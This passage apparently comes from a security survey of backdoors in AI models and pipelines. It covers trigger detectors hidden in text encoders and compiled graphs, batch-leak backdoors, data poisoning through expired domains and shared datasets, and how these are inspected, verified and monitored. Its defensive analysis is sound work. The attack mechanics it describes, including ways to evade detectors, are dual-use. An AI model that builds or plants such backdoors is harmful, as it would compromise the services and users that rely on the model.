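The function σ maps any value to a number between 0 and 1. Because z and τ are whole numbers, a match gives σ(50), which is almost exactly 1, and a mismatch gives at most σ(−50), which is almost exactly 0. This acts like an "if" statement but looks like ordinary neural-network arithmetic.

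Fine-tuning changes neither part, because the detector has no parameters and the attacker stores s as a constant. Retraining from scratch would probably disarm this backdoor, because the direction s means "violence" only in the representation that the original weights produce. With new weights, the encoder would still add s, but the result would be unpredictable. Few deployers, however, have the data or hardware to retrain a text encoder.

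For the image tests, the trigger was a Cyrillic "o" in the word "of". Briglia and colleagues steered the pictures towards nudity or violence and asked InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, whether each picture contained that content. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for triggered prompts.

| Generator and planted content | COCO (10,481 prompts) | VISU (1,600) | MMA-Diffusion (463) | Ring-a-Bell (44) |
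|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, nudity | 19.3 | 19.6 | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, violence | 27.0 | 29.9 | 78.8 | 72.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, nudity | 46.9 | 48.1 | 71.9 | 75.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, violence | 52.4 | 76.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| FLUX, nudity | 90.5 | 90.1 | 95.7 | 75.0 |
| FLUX, violence | 91.4 | 89.4 | 99.6 | 95.5 |

Without the trigger, InstructBLIP flagged violence in at most 0.4% of pictures for any prompt set. It flagged nudity in fewer than 1% of pictures for COCO and VISU, but in 14% to 23% for Ring-a-Bell, although those prompts were supposed to be safe. The COCO results are the most useful for a deployer because they come from thousands of ordinary captions. The backdoor worked on about a fifth to a quarter of these prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on more than nine in ten in FLUX.

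Briglia and colleagues suggest that the newer systems are easier to steer because they include T5, a more expressive text encoder. But the researchers modified every text encoder in each system, and the generators differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of T5. They also slightly overstate the FLUX results, reporting increases above 85 percentage points across the datasets when the increase for nudity on Ring-a-Bell was 61.4 points.

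The same method worked on models that answer questions about pictures. With the trigger, both models tested declared every harmful image in two datasets harmless. Such a model would fail as a safety filter whenever the trigger appeared. The trigger in this test was the word "image", which ordinary users type often, so a real attacker would need a rarer one to stay hidden.

One compromised text encoder can affect many services because developers rarely train their own. An image generator, a picture search engine and a question-answering service can all use the same encoder. If it shifts its representation of a prompt, every service receives the shifted version. Encoders can also share code. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, all the encoders based on CLIP, a widely used model that links text and images, run from a single source file. An attacker who altered a copy of that file could reach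 several encoders at once, although each would need its own steering vector. The experiments computed a new vector for each task, so they do not measure how one compromised encoder would affect different kinds of service.

The attacker could deliver the altered code through ordinary channels. Hugging Face lets a provider publish custom model code alongside the weights, and the user must permit that code to run. Well-known models from Microsoft and Salesforce require the same permission, so the request is not a warning sign. The attacker could also publish a supposedly faster version of a popular model as a software package on GitHub.

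### Backdoors from exporters, compilers and architecture search

A developer can check every line of a model's source code and still deploy a backdoor, because the tools that transform the model before it runs could insert one. An exporter converts the model to a standard format such as ONNX, and a compiler rewrites its computational graph to suit particular hardware. Childress and colleagues compare the danger to one described in 1984 by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who explained how a compiler could insert a backdoor into a program whose source code was clean.

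ImpNet, an attack that Clifford and colleagues published in 2024, applies this to neural networks. According to Childress and colleagues, the compromised compiler adds a trigger detector and a hidden branch to its intermediate representation, the compiler's internal version of the graph. The branch responds only to a very specific binary pattern in the input, so ordinary accuracy tests show no change. The source code and the developer's trained model contain no trace of the backdoor. An inspector would have to examine the compiled version that the deployer runs.

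Someone with access to a deployed model can also tamper with it. A survey by Childress and colleagues describes an attack by Qi and colleagues that overwrites a few filters in a trained classifier with a tiny malicious network. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered pictures from the ImageNet dataset and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2%. The survey treats this as an architectural attack, but overwriting existing filters need not add any operation to the graph, so an inspector who checked only the operations and connections could miss it.

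An attacker could also plant a backdoor through architecture search, in which the developer's software tries many network designs and keeps the one that performs best. The attacker could tamper with the scoring rule or add a malicious building block to the set the software chooses from. The winning design is often so irregular that one more odd connection would not stand out.

Evidence is mixed on whether a search can find a working backdoor by itself. Bober-Irizar and colleagues altered DARTS, a search method, to favour designs that did worse when the trigger was present. The effect was too small to change many predictions, and fine-tuning erased it within a few passes over the data. The only backdoors that lasted used triggers that no valid picture could contain, such as negative pixel values. The researchers blamed these weak results on the limited range of connections that DARTS can choose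 from.

*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) instead uses a trained generator to produce a different trigger for each picture. The paper argues that such triggers are harder to detect than one universal pattern and easier to exploit through the architecture alone. Childress and colleagues describe the paper's search method, EVAS, as rewarding designs that contain a dormant shortcut. The attacker would need to alter each digital picture before it reached the model, so these triggers would not suit someone who wanted to fool a camera with a fixed sticker.

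### Leaks between users of a hosted model

Besides changing a user's result, an architectural backdoor can leak information between users. Hosted services often process several users' requests together, in a batch, to save computation. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture that passes information between those requests. Childress and colleagues summarise the attack as letting one user read, overwrite or subtly bias another's results. An inspector therefore also has to check for connections between items in a batch, which a normal model should process separately.

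This kind of leak already occurs by accident. Childress and colleagues report that 269 real ONNX models leaked data between inputs because their developers misused an operator that stores numbers in fewer bits.

### Have any been found in public repositories?

As of July 2025, nobody had publicly shown that a suspected architectural backdoor in a model repository could be triggered. The suspected cases are unusual branches that Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI, flagged in ONNX and TensorFlow models on Hugging Face. One was in a public file called SoccerTwos.onnx, which Guardian labelled "suspicious".

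Childress and colleagues contradict themselves about these cases. They first note that no public analysis has shown that the branches can be triggered, and treat the branches as suspicious, not confirmed. They later call Protect AI's findings the first confirmed examples of backdoors inserted during export and describe the branches as dormant until specific inputs arrived. They do not identify any such input there or say what the models did in response, so the cautious account is more credible.

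The scanner's totals do not settle the matter either. Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions and reported about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. The survey's introduction implies that all of these issues were backdoor-like branches, but the survey later describes them more broadly as unsafe or suspicious. A flagged branch may also be harmless. Langford and colleagues point out that part of YOLOv5, a legitimate object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor. To confirm a backdoor, someone would have to find an input that activates the branch and show that the branch changes the model's output in a way the developer did not intend.

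Briglia and colleagues argued in July 2026 that attackers could realistically compromise shared AI components, citing a supply-chain attack on the LiteLLM software earlier that year. That incident shows that attackers target software AI developers depend on, but it did not involve an architectural backdoor.

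## How well does inspecting an architecture work?

Inspecting an architecture means finding out which components a system contains, how they connect and what operations each one executes. This can expose an architectural backdoor, which sits in the computational graph, but not a backdoor in the learned weights. However, people who read model code miss most architectural backdoors, and the automated checks are either narrow or largely untested.

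A deployer can work in this order:

1. List every component and its source.
2. Compare each model definition and exported graph with a trusted reference.
3. Search the graph for direct input-to-output paths, stored constants that the model compares with the input, and operators that nobody can explain.
4. Restrict custom code when loading a model.
5. Verify signatures and hashes.
6. Monitor the model while it runs.

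These steps come from different researchers, who tested them separately or not at all.

### Listing the components

The list should include the trained models, tokenizers, safety filters, resizing code, and the exporter and compiler that produce the final files. For each item, the deployer records the version, the supplier and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Security engineers call this inventory a bill of materials. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software inventories, have fields for AI models and datasets.

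Indirect dependencies belong on the list too. Briglia and colleagues point out that a project's configuration file can name an attacker's model package as a dependency, so a developer who installs the project also installs the attacker's code without choosing it.

An inventory reveals components that nobody knew were there, but it doesn't detect backdoors. It also saves time when someone else finds a problem. After the attack on LiteLLM in 2026, for example, a company with an up-to-date list could have looked up which of its systems used the affected software.

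### Comparing a model with a trusted reference

Engineers who write a person detector and export it to ONNX can list the operators and connections in both their own definition and the exported file, then investigate anything that appears only in the export. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers save a specification of the intended architecture for this purpose. The comparison needs no training data and little computing power. It can catch a branch that a compromised exporter added, which nobody could find by reading the model's source code.

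The comparison can reveal a backdoor only if the reference doesn't contain it too. If the attacker designed the architecture, the reference and the deployed model contain the same backdoor, so they match. Someone who downloads a well-known model such as CLIP can use the definition in the official library as the reference, but for an obscure model they may have no independent reference.

Exporters and compilers also change graphs for good reasons, such as merging several operations into a single faster one, so a clean model may not match its source exactly. Deterministic builds, in which the same source and tools always produce the same file, make the comparison easier. A company can build the model on two separate machines and investigate any difference. But if both machines run the same compromised compiler, both files will contain the backdoor and still match.

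Langford and colleagues advise checking the compiled graph after all optimisations have run. The compiled graph is harder to read than the original but closer to what the deployer will execute.

### Searching the graph

Without a reference, the inspector has to judge the graph by itself. A large model can have thousands of operations, but only a few places need close attention, because in a typical network a trigger detector can read only the raw input, the final output or the output of a frozen encoder. Langford and colleagues suggest following each of these through the graph and checking that nothing tampers with it before it reaches the trainable layers. An inspector who also checked what happens to the final output could find their GoogLeNet backdoor.

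The text-encoder backdoor that Briglia and colleagues built should also stand out. It passes the prompt's token IDs to a late layer, which wouldn't normally need them, and stores the trigger's token ID as a constant. An inspector who found that constant could look it up in the tokenizer's vocabulary, type the trigger into a prompt and see what changed. The lookup wouldn't work on a detector that Küchler and colleagues designed, because it compares a constant with a sum of internal values, not with a token ID.

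Torchviz, a tool that draws PyTorch models, shows only components that have parameters, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors. Briglia and colleagues stored their steering vector as a buffer, a fixed array that PyTorch saves with the model but does not train. An inspector should therefore list buffers and constants as well as trainable parameters.

Unexplained operators are harder to define. Langford and colleagues suggest banning chains of operations that have no learned parameters, because a precise trigger detector needs several such operations in a row. Some legitimate functions, such as Mish, have the same structure, so the inspector would need a list of exceptions. A list of forbidden formulas would not work, because the researchers found 7,709 almost exact NAND gates besides the exact ones.

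An inspector who finds a suspicious branch can delete it and run the same ordinary pictures through both versions of the model. A precise trigger detector has no effect until the trigger appears, so deleting it should leave every output unchanged, whereas deleting a working part of the model would normally change some outputs. The test can't prove malice, because developers also leave harmless dead code in their models. But if a branch does nothing on a large and varied set of pictures, the deployer can probably do without it.

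If a model still seems suspect, Langford and colleagues propose adding a small trained layer before it and another after it. The first layer slightly changes the input, which can spoil a trigger that depends on exact values. In their tests, even a simple convolutional layer disrupted the backdoors with a small loss of accuracy, although they describe the backdoors as only partially disabled.

### How often do human reviewers find a backdoor?

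Two small studies have tested whether people can find architectural backdoors by reading code. Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate student and five PhD candidates. Childress and colleagues incorrectly call these participants professional reviewers.

In the first part, participants did not know about the backdoors. They looked at two architectures for a minute each and chose the one they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, they chose the backdoored architecture 12 times out of 36. Familiarity and simple code influenced their choices more than the backdoor did.

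The participants then learned that the files might contain backdoors. Each participant reviewed several files, with two minutes for each, and they found the backdoor in 11 of the 30 reviews of backdoored files (37%). The paper prints the total as 10, but its rows add up to 11, which matches the reported percentage.

They also suspected something in 10 of 25 reviews of clean files (40%). They most often suspected a standard routine that downloads trained weights. That was reasonable, because downloaded weights can contain a backdoor of their own, but the routine itself was harmless. They next most often suspected a routine that rescales pictures using fixed numbers.

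The difficulty of finding a backdoor depended heavily on where it was. Participants found the ones in ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 in 8 of 11 reviews, but the one in GoogLeNet in only 1 of 8. The backdoor in Swin Transformer used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like a Latin "x", so several different variables looked the same. Participants found it in only one in six reviews, even though the code editor highlighted the unusual characters. A simple automated search for non-Latin characters would have found it every time.

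Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study in 2026 with one master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry. Each participant received four files: clean and backdoored definitions of Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, and of BLIP, which matches pictures with text. The backdoor changed about 1% to 1.5% of each model's definition.

For the first 15 minutes, participants knew nothing about backdoors and chose the version they preferred. Eight of the 14 chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL file and ten chose the backdoored BLIP file. Nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them, described how the backdoor would behave and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

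These numbers are too small to support precise conclusions. If all 14 people had chosen at random, ten or more would have picked the backdoored BLIP file about 9% of the time, so the result doesn't show that participants preferred the backdoored code. Although no one succeeded on BLIP, the true success rate could still be almost one in five. The participants also had little time. A professional auditor with a week might do much better, but would first have to find the right file in the repository, which the researchers had already done for their participants.

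A trusted reference could also help. In the 2026 study, each participant had both the clean file and the backdoored file for the same model. If the files were otherwise identical, a line-by-line comparison would have narrowed the search to the 1% or so that differed.

Language models could also review architectures. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave their six backdoored files to GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. GPT-3.5 found none of the backdoors. Bard found many of them and generally did better than the human participants, but it often flagged harmless code and sometimes refused to answer. Both models are long out of date, so the test does not show how well a current one would do.

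### Interval bounds, formal proofs and scanners

Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested using interval bound propagation to automate part of the search, but did not test it. This method starts with the range of values each input can take and calculates the range each operation can produce. A trigger detector's range stays the same whatever the learned weights are, unlike that of an ordinary layer.

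Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so when the checkerboard detector has β and δ set to 1 and α set to 10, each of its two factors must lie between 0 and about 224. Multiplying the ranges gives a bound of about 50,000 on the detector's output, and retraining the model would not change this bound. It is roughly four times the real maximum of about 12,400, because the method ignores that the same pixel cannot be both black and white.

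A program that flagged every component with a fixed output range would also flag many harmless ones, including the sigmoid function, which always returns a number between 0 and 1. The trigger detector in the backdoored text encoder uses a sigmoid too, so its range alone would not distinguish it from legitimate code.

Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a chosen set without testing each one. Childress and colleagues explain how an inspector could use Reluplex or its successor Marabou, two programs that do this for neural networks. The inspector picks a clean picture and asks whether any almost identical picture would activate a suspicious branch. The program may prove that none would, in which case the model is safe for that small neighbourhood, or it may find a picture that triggers the branch.

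The proof covers only triggers that stay within the chosen neighbourhood. Ma and colleagues designed an invisible trigger that changes each pixel by at most one brightness level. A proof that allowed changes of up to two levels would cover it, if the program could handle the detector's rounding and cosine. That proof would not cover a black-and-white checkerboard, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The proof would also apply only to the pictures the inspector chose and the version of the model the inspector checked, so a compiler could still add a backdoor afterwards. Childress and colleagues consider the method too slow for large models with many branches.

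Repository scanners work on a much larger scale because they look for known patterns. Protect AI's Guardian, which flagged the backdoor-like branches in public models, has one rule for suspicious ONNX graphs and another for TensorFlow. In its first six months, it covered 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. A scanner can quickly point an inspector to a file worth checking. But without a false-positive rate and a test on known backdoors, nobody can tell how many of its warnings are correct or how many backdoors it misses.

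Few public test collections could settle how well architecture inspection works. Round 15 of TrojAI, a US government programme for detecting backdoors, was the first such collection to include ONNX files with hidden branches, according to Childress and colleagues. As of mid-2025, public collections still largely lacked backdoors added by a compiler and triggers shared by several branches.

### Checking for leaks between users

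One check can give a definite answer for backdoors that leak data between users' requests in a batch. Küchler and colleagues built such a backdoor into the first layer of a language model. If the attacker's prompt begins with "@@get", the attacker receives another user's answer, and if it begins with "@@set", the other user receives the attacker's answer.

Both commands work every time because they only copy memory, but neither reveals the other user's prompt. A third version, called steering, makes the model repeat the user's prompt in its answer. In tests on 100 text samples with each of three models, using one of two wordings and the best choice of layer, the models repeated the prompt 88% to 100% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% without the backdoor. Other layers worked much less well, but an attacker can try them all before releasing the model. The attacker can't choose whose request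 ends up in the same batch, so spying on a particular person is hard.

The researchers' defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, tracks which users could have influenced each value in the model. It gives every user in the batch a number. For each value, it then stores the lowest and highest user numbers that could have affected it, and it combines these pairs whenever an operation combines values:

(a₁, b₁) ⋆ (a₂, b₂) = (min(a₁, a₂), max(b₁, b₂))

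A pixel from user 2's picture starts with the label (2, 2). The model's weights belong to no user, so they have the neutral label (+∞, −∞), and multiplying the pixel by a weight still gives (2, 2). If an operation mixes in a value from user 1, the result is (1, 2). Later operations can only lower the first number or raise the second, so the label can't return to (2, 2). At the end, the checker checks that every part of user 2's output still has the label (2, 2).

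This uses fewer resources than keeping a list of users for every value, and it produces the same result because the two numbers are equal only if a single user is involved. The checker tracks which users could influence each value, not the value itself, so it works even when the trigger is unknown.

Küchler and colleagues ran it on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 of them free of leaks and found accidental leaks in 269. The cause was always the DynamicQuantizeLinear operator, which calculates the range of values across the whole batch, so one user's data can affect how it rounds another's. The researchers think these leaks may be hard to exploit.

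The checker reached neither verdict on the remaining 1,050 files, more than 60% of the total. To reach a verdict, it needs a rule for every operator in the graph and a fixed size for every array, and someone has to establish which dimension separates the users. When it did run, it took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors, even for the most complex models. A deployer needs to run the check only once for each version of a model.

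Each proof covers a single set of input sizes. An attacker could build a backdoor that works only at another size, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every variant that a service will run. The proof also assumes that the compiler and server are trustworthy, and it does not cover indirect leaks, such as differences in response time. Most importantly for image pipelines, it covers only leaks between users. A number-plate reader that gives a false answer when the attacker's sticker is in the image would still pass, because it leaks nothing from one user to another.

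### Restricting code and verifying files

A deployer can remove some architectural backdoors without finding them. If Hugging Face's Transformers library already defines the architecture, the deployer can use that definition instead of the provider's code and load only the provider's weights. Any backdoor in the provider's code then never runs. If the provider has saved a steering vector with the weights, the library's definition will have no matching entry for it, and the deployer should investigate any warning about unexpected entries.

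Some models need custom code. The deployer can review this code, save a copy and load only that copy, so that the provider cannot change it later. The review may still miss a backdoor, as the studies of human reviewers suggest.

Refusing custom code does not block every attack. An attacker's software package can put its model code on the developer's machine during installation, so the code runs without a permission prompt from the library. An ONNX file contains its own graph and can carry a backdoor made entirely of standard operators. TensorFlow's SavedModel format can also carry commands that run on the user's computer when it loads the model. Childress and colleagues describe work by Zhu and colleagues, who embedded such commands using a few ordinary TensorFlow functions. They recommend allowing only approved operators and loading untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment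 with limited access to the rest of the system.

Hashes and signatures protect files on their way from the publisher to the deployer. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. A signature also identifies who approved the file. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Together, these checks detect when an attacker replaces a model on a download site or alters it in storage.

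Signatures do nothing against a malicious publisher. In the attack that Briglia and colleagues describe, the provider plants the backdoor before release and could give the backdoored model a valid signature. The publisher's signature also does not cover later changes to the model. Exporting or compiling a model creates a new file with a new hash, so the deployer has to sign and check its own builds as well.

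Langford and colleagues cite a Google project for verifying model weights and argue that such checks should extend to architectures and their individual parts. They regard full provenance as the only way to truly trust a model. Childress and colleagues also recommend signed, reproducible builds, but warn that these create extra work for an organisation and cannot rule out hardware tampering.

### Monitoring a model while it runs

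If a backdoor gets past all of these checks, a deployer may still notice when someone uses it. Briglia and colleagues built a detector for this. It relies on neighbouring layers of a model usually representing an input in similar ways, a similarity that a backdoor disturbs when it adds a steering vector at one layer.

For each request, the detector takes the model's internal values after every layer and calculates the cosine similarity between each layer and the next:

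cos(φ₁, φ₂) = (φ₁ · φ₂) / (‖φ₁‖ ‖φ₂‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two sets of values point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. BLIP's text encoder produces 12 such numbers. For Qwen3-VL, the researchers calculated the similarity in three ways for each of 36 steps between layers, which gives 108 numbers.

They then trained an isolation forest, which consists of many random decision trees, on the numbers from clean requests. Each tree repeatedly splits the requests at a random cut-off on one of the numbers. An unusual request tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so it gets a more suspicious score. The researchers used other clean requests to choose the score at which the detector raises an alert.

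On BLIP, the detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered requests (92.4%) and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered requests and wrongly flagged 2.6% of 500 clean ones. Triggered requests made up a large share of the test but would probably be very rare in real use. The table shows the expected results for a million clean requests and ten triggered ones if the same rates held.

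| Model | False alarms | Triggered requests caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 99,300 | About 9 of 10 | About 1 in 10,700 |
| Qwen3-VL | 26,000 | 10 of 10 | About 1 in 2,600 |

At one minute per alert, checking the alerts for Qwen3-VL would take more than 430 hours. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%. A test with 500 clean requests can't measure a rate that low. Showing it with 95% confidence would require about 300,000 clean requests with no false alarms.

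The detector offers some help with the review by estimating which word contributed most to an alert. On Qwen3-VL, it picked the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, and removing that word cancelled the alert in 491. On BLIP, it picked the right word in 94.0% of cases, and removing or correcting the word cancelled 87.8% of the alerts. A deployer could group alerts by word and look for one that recurs. Briglia and colleagues did not test this, however, and ten triggered requests might not stand out among thousands of false alarms.

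The detector's performance also depends on the clean requests used to train it. The trigger for Qwen3-VL was the common word "image", so training requests collected from real users would include some that set off the backdoor, and the detector might learn to treat them as normal. Training on prompts from a different kind of task could instead cause more false alarms than in the test. A deployer that only calls a hosted service cannot use this method.

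Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that they calibrated the detector against their own backdoors, which make one noticeable change at a single layer. An attacker who knew about the detector could spread the change over several layers, make each step smaller, or design the steering vector to keep neighbouring layers similar. The researchers did not test any of these attacks.

Work on language models suggests that detection also depends on the type of trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several detectors using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered input a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. Once the models had learned a simple trigger well, detectors that examine internal values scored above 0.94. They had more difficulty with a backdoor that responded only when a user's biography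 implied that the person was a software engineer, where the trigger was the meaning of the text rather than a single word. These backdoors were in the learned weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about architectural ones.

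## How can the collection of training images be controlled?

Inspecting a model's architecture cannot reveal a backdoor that came from training images, so the first defence is to keep the attacker's images out of the training set. To do that, a developer has to know where each image came from and limit how much any one supplier can contribute.

### How an outsider's image gets in

Crowdsourcing is an attacker's most direct route into the training data, because the developer invites strangers to send or label pictures and the attacker can sign up. Datta and Shadbolt also mention active learning, in which people label new examples interactively while the developer is still improving the model. An attacker who works as a labeller can assign false labels even without choosing the pictures.

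User uploads carry the same risk. If a photo-editing service trains its enhancer on customers' pictures, anyone with an account can contribute training images. The service can make an attack harder by accepting only the large, sharp picture used as the target and shrinking it with its own code to make the input. The self-obfuscation attack needs a trigger in the input and a ruined target, so the attacker has to supply both images. Someone who can upload only the target can still send noise, but the shrunken input will then be noise too. An image-scaling attack can get around this defence by making a picture look completely different once software has shrunk it.

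Developers of text-to-image models mostly scrape their training images from the web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) describes training sets of 500 million to 5 billion scraped pictures, from which the collectors usually remove only those with missing or badly matched captions. An attacker can post pictures with chosen captions but does not know which of them a scraper will collect. Pictures that miss one training run may still enter a later one, because developers often update an existing model with new data instead of starting again. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 all continued from earlier versions.

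A company that sells a dataset may itself have scraped, crowdsourced or bought the images. The buyer should ask for the source of each image, because the seller's reputation doesn't show whether its suppliers can be trusted.

Developers also download small datasets that other people share for fine-tuning. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that blends its logo into a set of high-quality pictures and uploads the set to a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. When users fine-tune a generator on the set, it puts the logo on objects such as backpacks, although no prompt mentions the logo. If users post the generated pictures, other developers may train on them. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on pictures from the first, and it drew the logo too.

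### When the pictures behind a list of links change

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. This saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but the picture at an address can change after the maintainers have checked it.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call the resulting attack split-view poisoning. The cheapest way to carry it out is to buy an expired web domain. The new owner can then serve any picture at the old addresses, while the captions stay the same because they are stored in the list.

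At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. Older lists tend to contain more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets to find out whether anyone would download replacement images from them. They logged the requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

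They tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the set, and training an image-text model on the result. Attempts to make the model give a particular picture a wrong label of their choice succeeded 60% of the time. Attempts to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a particular picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. These attacks targeted single pictures and used no trigger, but replacing pictures this way would also work for planting a backdoor.

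The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In CC3M, a list of 3.3 million captioned pictures, one domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only serving advertisements. They also compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with a download from August 2022. About 183 million pictures, or 45% of the set, had changed. None of the few thousand domains they sampled looked malicious. With so many harmless changes, a developer can't treat a changed picture as evidence of an attack.

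### What content hashes prevent and what they cost

A maintainer can prevent substitution by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture along with its address. If h is the hash of the original and x′ is the file that a user downloads later, the download software keeps the file only if

H(x′) = h

where H is a function such as SHA-256. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same one.

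Requiring an exact hash match can remove much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M pictures from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the pictures still available and left a third of the original dataset. Websites resize, crop and re-encode pictures all the time, so most of the discarded pictures were probably harmless.

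A perceptual hash is designed to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so checking it would avoid discarding many pictures changed only in these ways. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's. The perceptual hashes that come with COYO-700M are therefore useful for finding accidental changes but offer little protection from a determined attacker.

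After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets that appeared in 2023 after the first version of the paper, still had no hashes.

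A developer should therefore check that the list contains hashes of the pictures themselves. The hashes in an earlier LAION release covered only the text of the address and caption, which does not protect the picture. The developer should also check that the download software uses the hashes. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had proper hashes, but nearly all the download scripts in circulation ignored them.

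Hashes don't help if the maintainer computed them after the attacker's picture was already in place. The developer also still depends on websites that may disappear. Anyone who can legally store the pictures should keep the downloaded files as well as the list, so that a later training run uses the same data.

### How many poisoned images does an attacker need?

Shan and colleagues tried to make image generators draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word, such as a cat for "dog". This differs slightly from a backdoor because the word is not secret, but in both cases the attacker must teach the model a false association through a few training examples.

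The researchers began with crude examples that paired pictures of cats with captions about dogs. When they trained a model from scratch on a million pictures, 500 such pairs made it draw the wrong thing 82% of the time, as judged by people, and 1,000 pairs raised this to 98%. When they updated popular pretrained models with 100,000 new pictures, about 750 pairs gave a success rate of 85%.

The refined attack, Nightshade, uses image-caption pairs that look correct. As in *BadSR*, the attacker slightly changes a real picture so that its features come close to those of another picture. For example, a photo of a dog is given features close to those of a generated cat, but a person still sees a dog with a correct caption. The attacker also picks captions that focus on the word "dog" and uses typical cat pictures, so that all the poisoned examples push the model in the same direction. With these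 refinements, 50 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%.

So few poisoned pictures can be enough because only clean pictures of the same thing counteract them. Shan and colleagues examined LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned pictures, and found that more than 92% of the nouns each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. In the model trained from scratch, each target word had about 2,260 related clean pictures on average. The number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success was consistently about 2% of the number of related clean pictures, which would be about 45 for a typical word. Adding a million pictures of bridges to the dataset should therefore make little difference to an attack on "dog".

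The 2% rule does not apply when a pretrained model is updated. Those models had already learned each word from an average of 986,000 related pictures, so the rule would require almost 20,000 poisoned ones, but 200 among 100,000 new pictures were enough for the attack to work. A developer who fine-tunes a well-trained model therefore can't rely on its clean history for protection. Adding clean data later doesn't help much either. After Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 500 pictures, they trained it on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still worked 84% of the time.

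Jang and colleagues had a harder task because they wanted their logo to appear whatever the prompt. They used a set of 78 tarot cards and a set of 3,000 pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. When they poisoned a quarter of the Midjourney pictures, the logo appeared in about one output in ten. Tying the logo to the word "backpack" took far fewer poisoned pictures, because there were fewer clean pictures to offset them.

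The table gives results from both studies. The counts for the logo attacks are the reported percentages multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Attack | Pictures in the training or fine-tuning set | Poisoned pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, mislabelled pairs, training from scratch | 1,000,000 | 500 | Wrong subject in 82% |
| Shan and colleagues, refined pairs, updating a model | 100,000 | 200 | Wrong subject in over 84% |
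| Jang and colleagues, logo for any prompt | 3,000 | 750 | Logo in 10.5% |
| Jang and colleagues, logo for any prompt | 3,000 | 3,000 | Logo in 45.0% |
| Jang and colleagues, logo for any prompt | 78 | About 20 | Logo in 14.3% |
| Jang and colleagues, logo for "backpack" | 3,000 | 30 | Logo in 8.5% |
| Jang and colleagues, logo for "backpack" | 3,000 | 150 | Logo in 48.5% |

Experiments on CLIP also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the dataset. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes an attack in which 75 to 250 examples with poisoned captions were enough to plant backdoors triggered by a word or sentence. As the dataset grew at a constant poison rate, the attack's success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off. A noisier dataset required more of them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of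 Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for language models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though language models may behave differently from CLIP.

Other studies of image generators give the amount of poisoned data only as a percentage. In *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), poisoning 5% of the training pairs gave success rates of 74% to 100% on two versions of Stable Diffusion, while results at 1% varied widely. *TooBad* (2026) uses an optimised trigger and reports 68.4% success at a poison rate of 0.2% and 93% at 1%. The older attacks in the same comparison never succeeded at those rates. A developer can't turn these rates into a safe number of pictures, because 0.2% is 100 pictures in a set of 50,000 but 800,000 in a set of 400 million.

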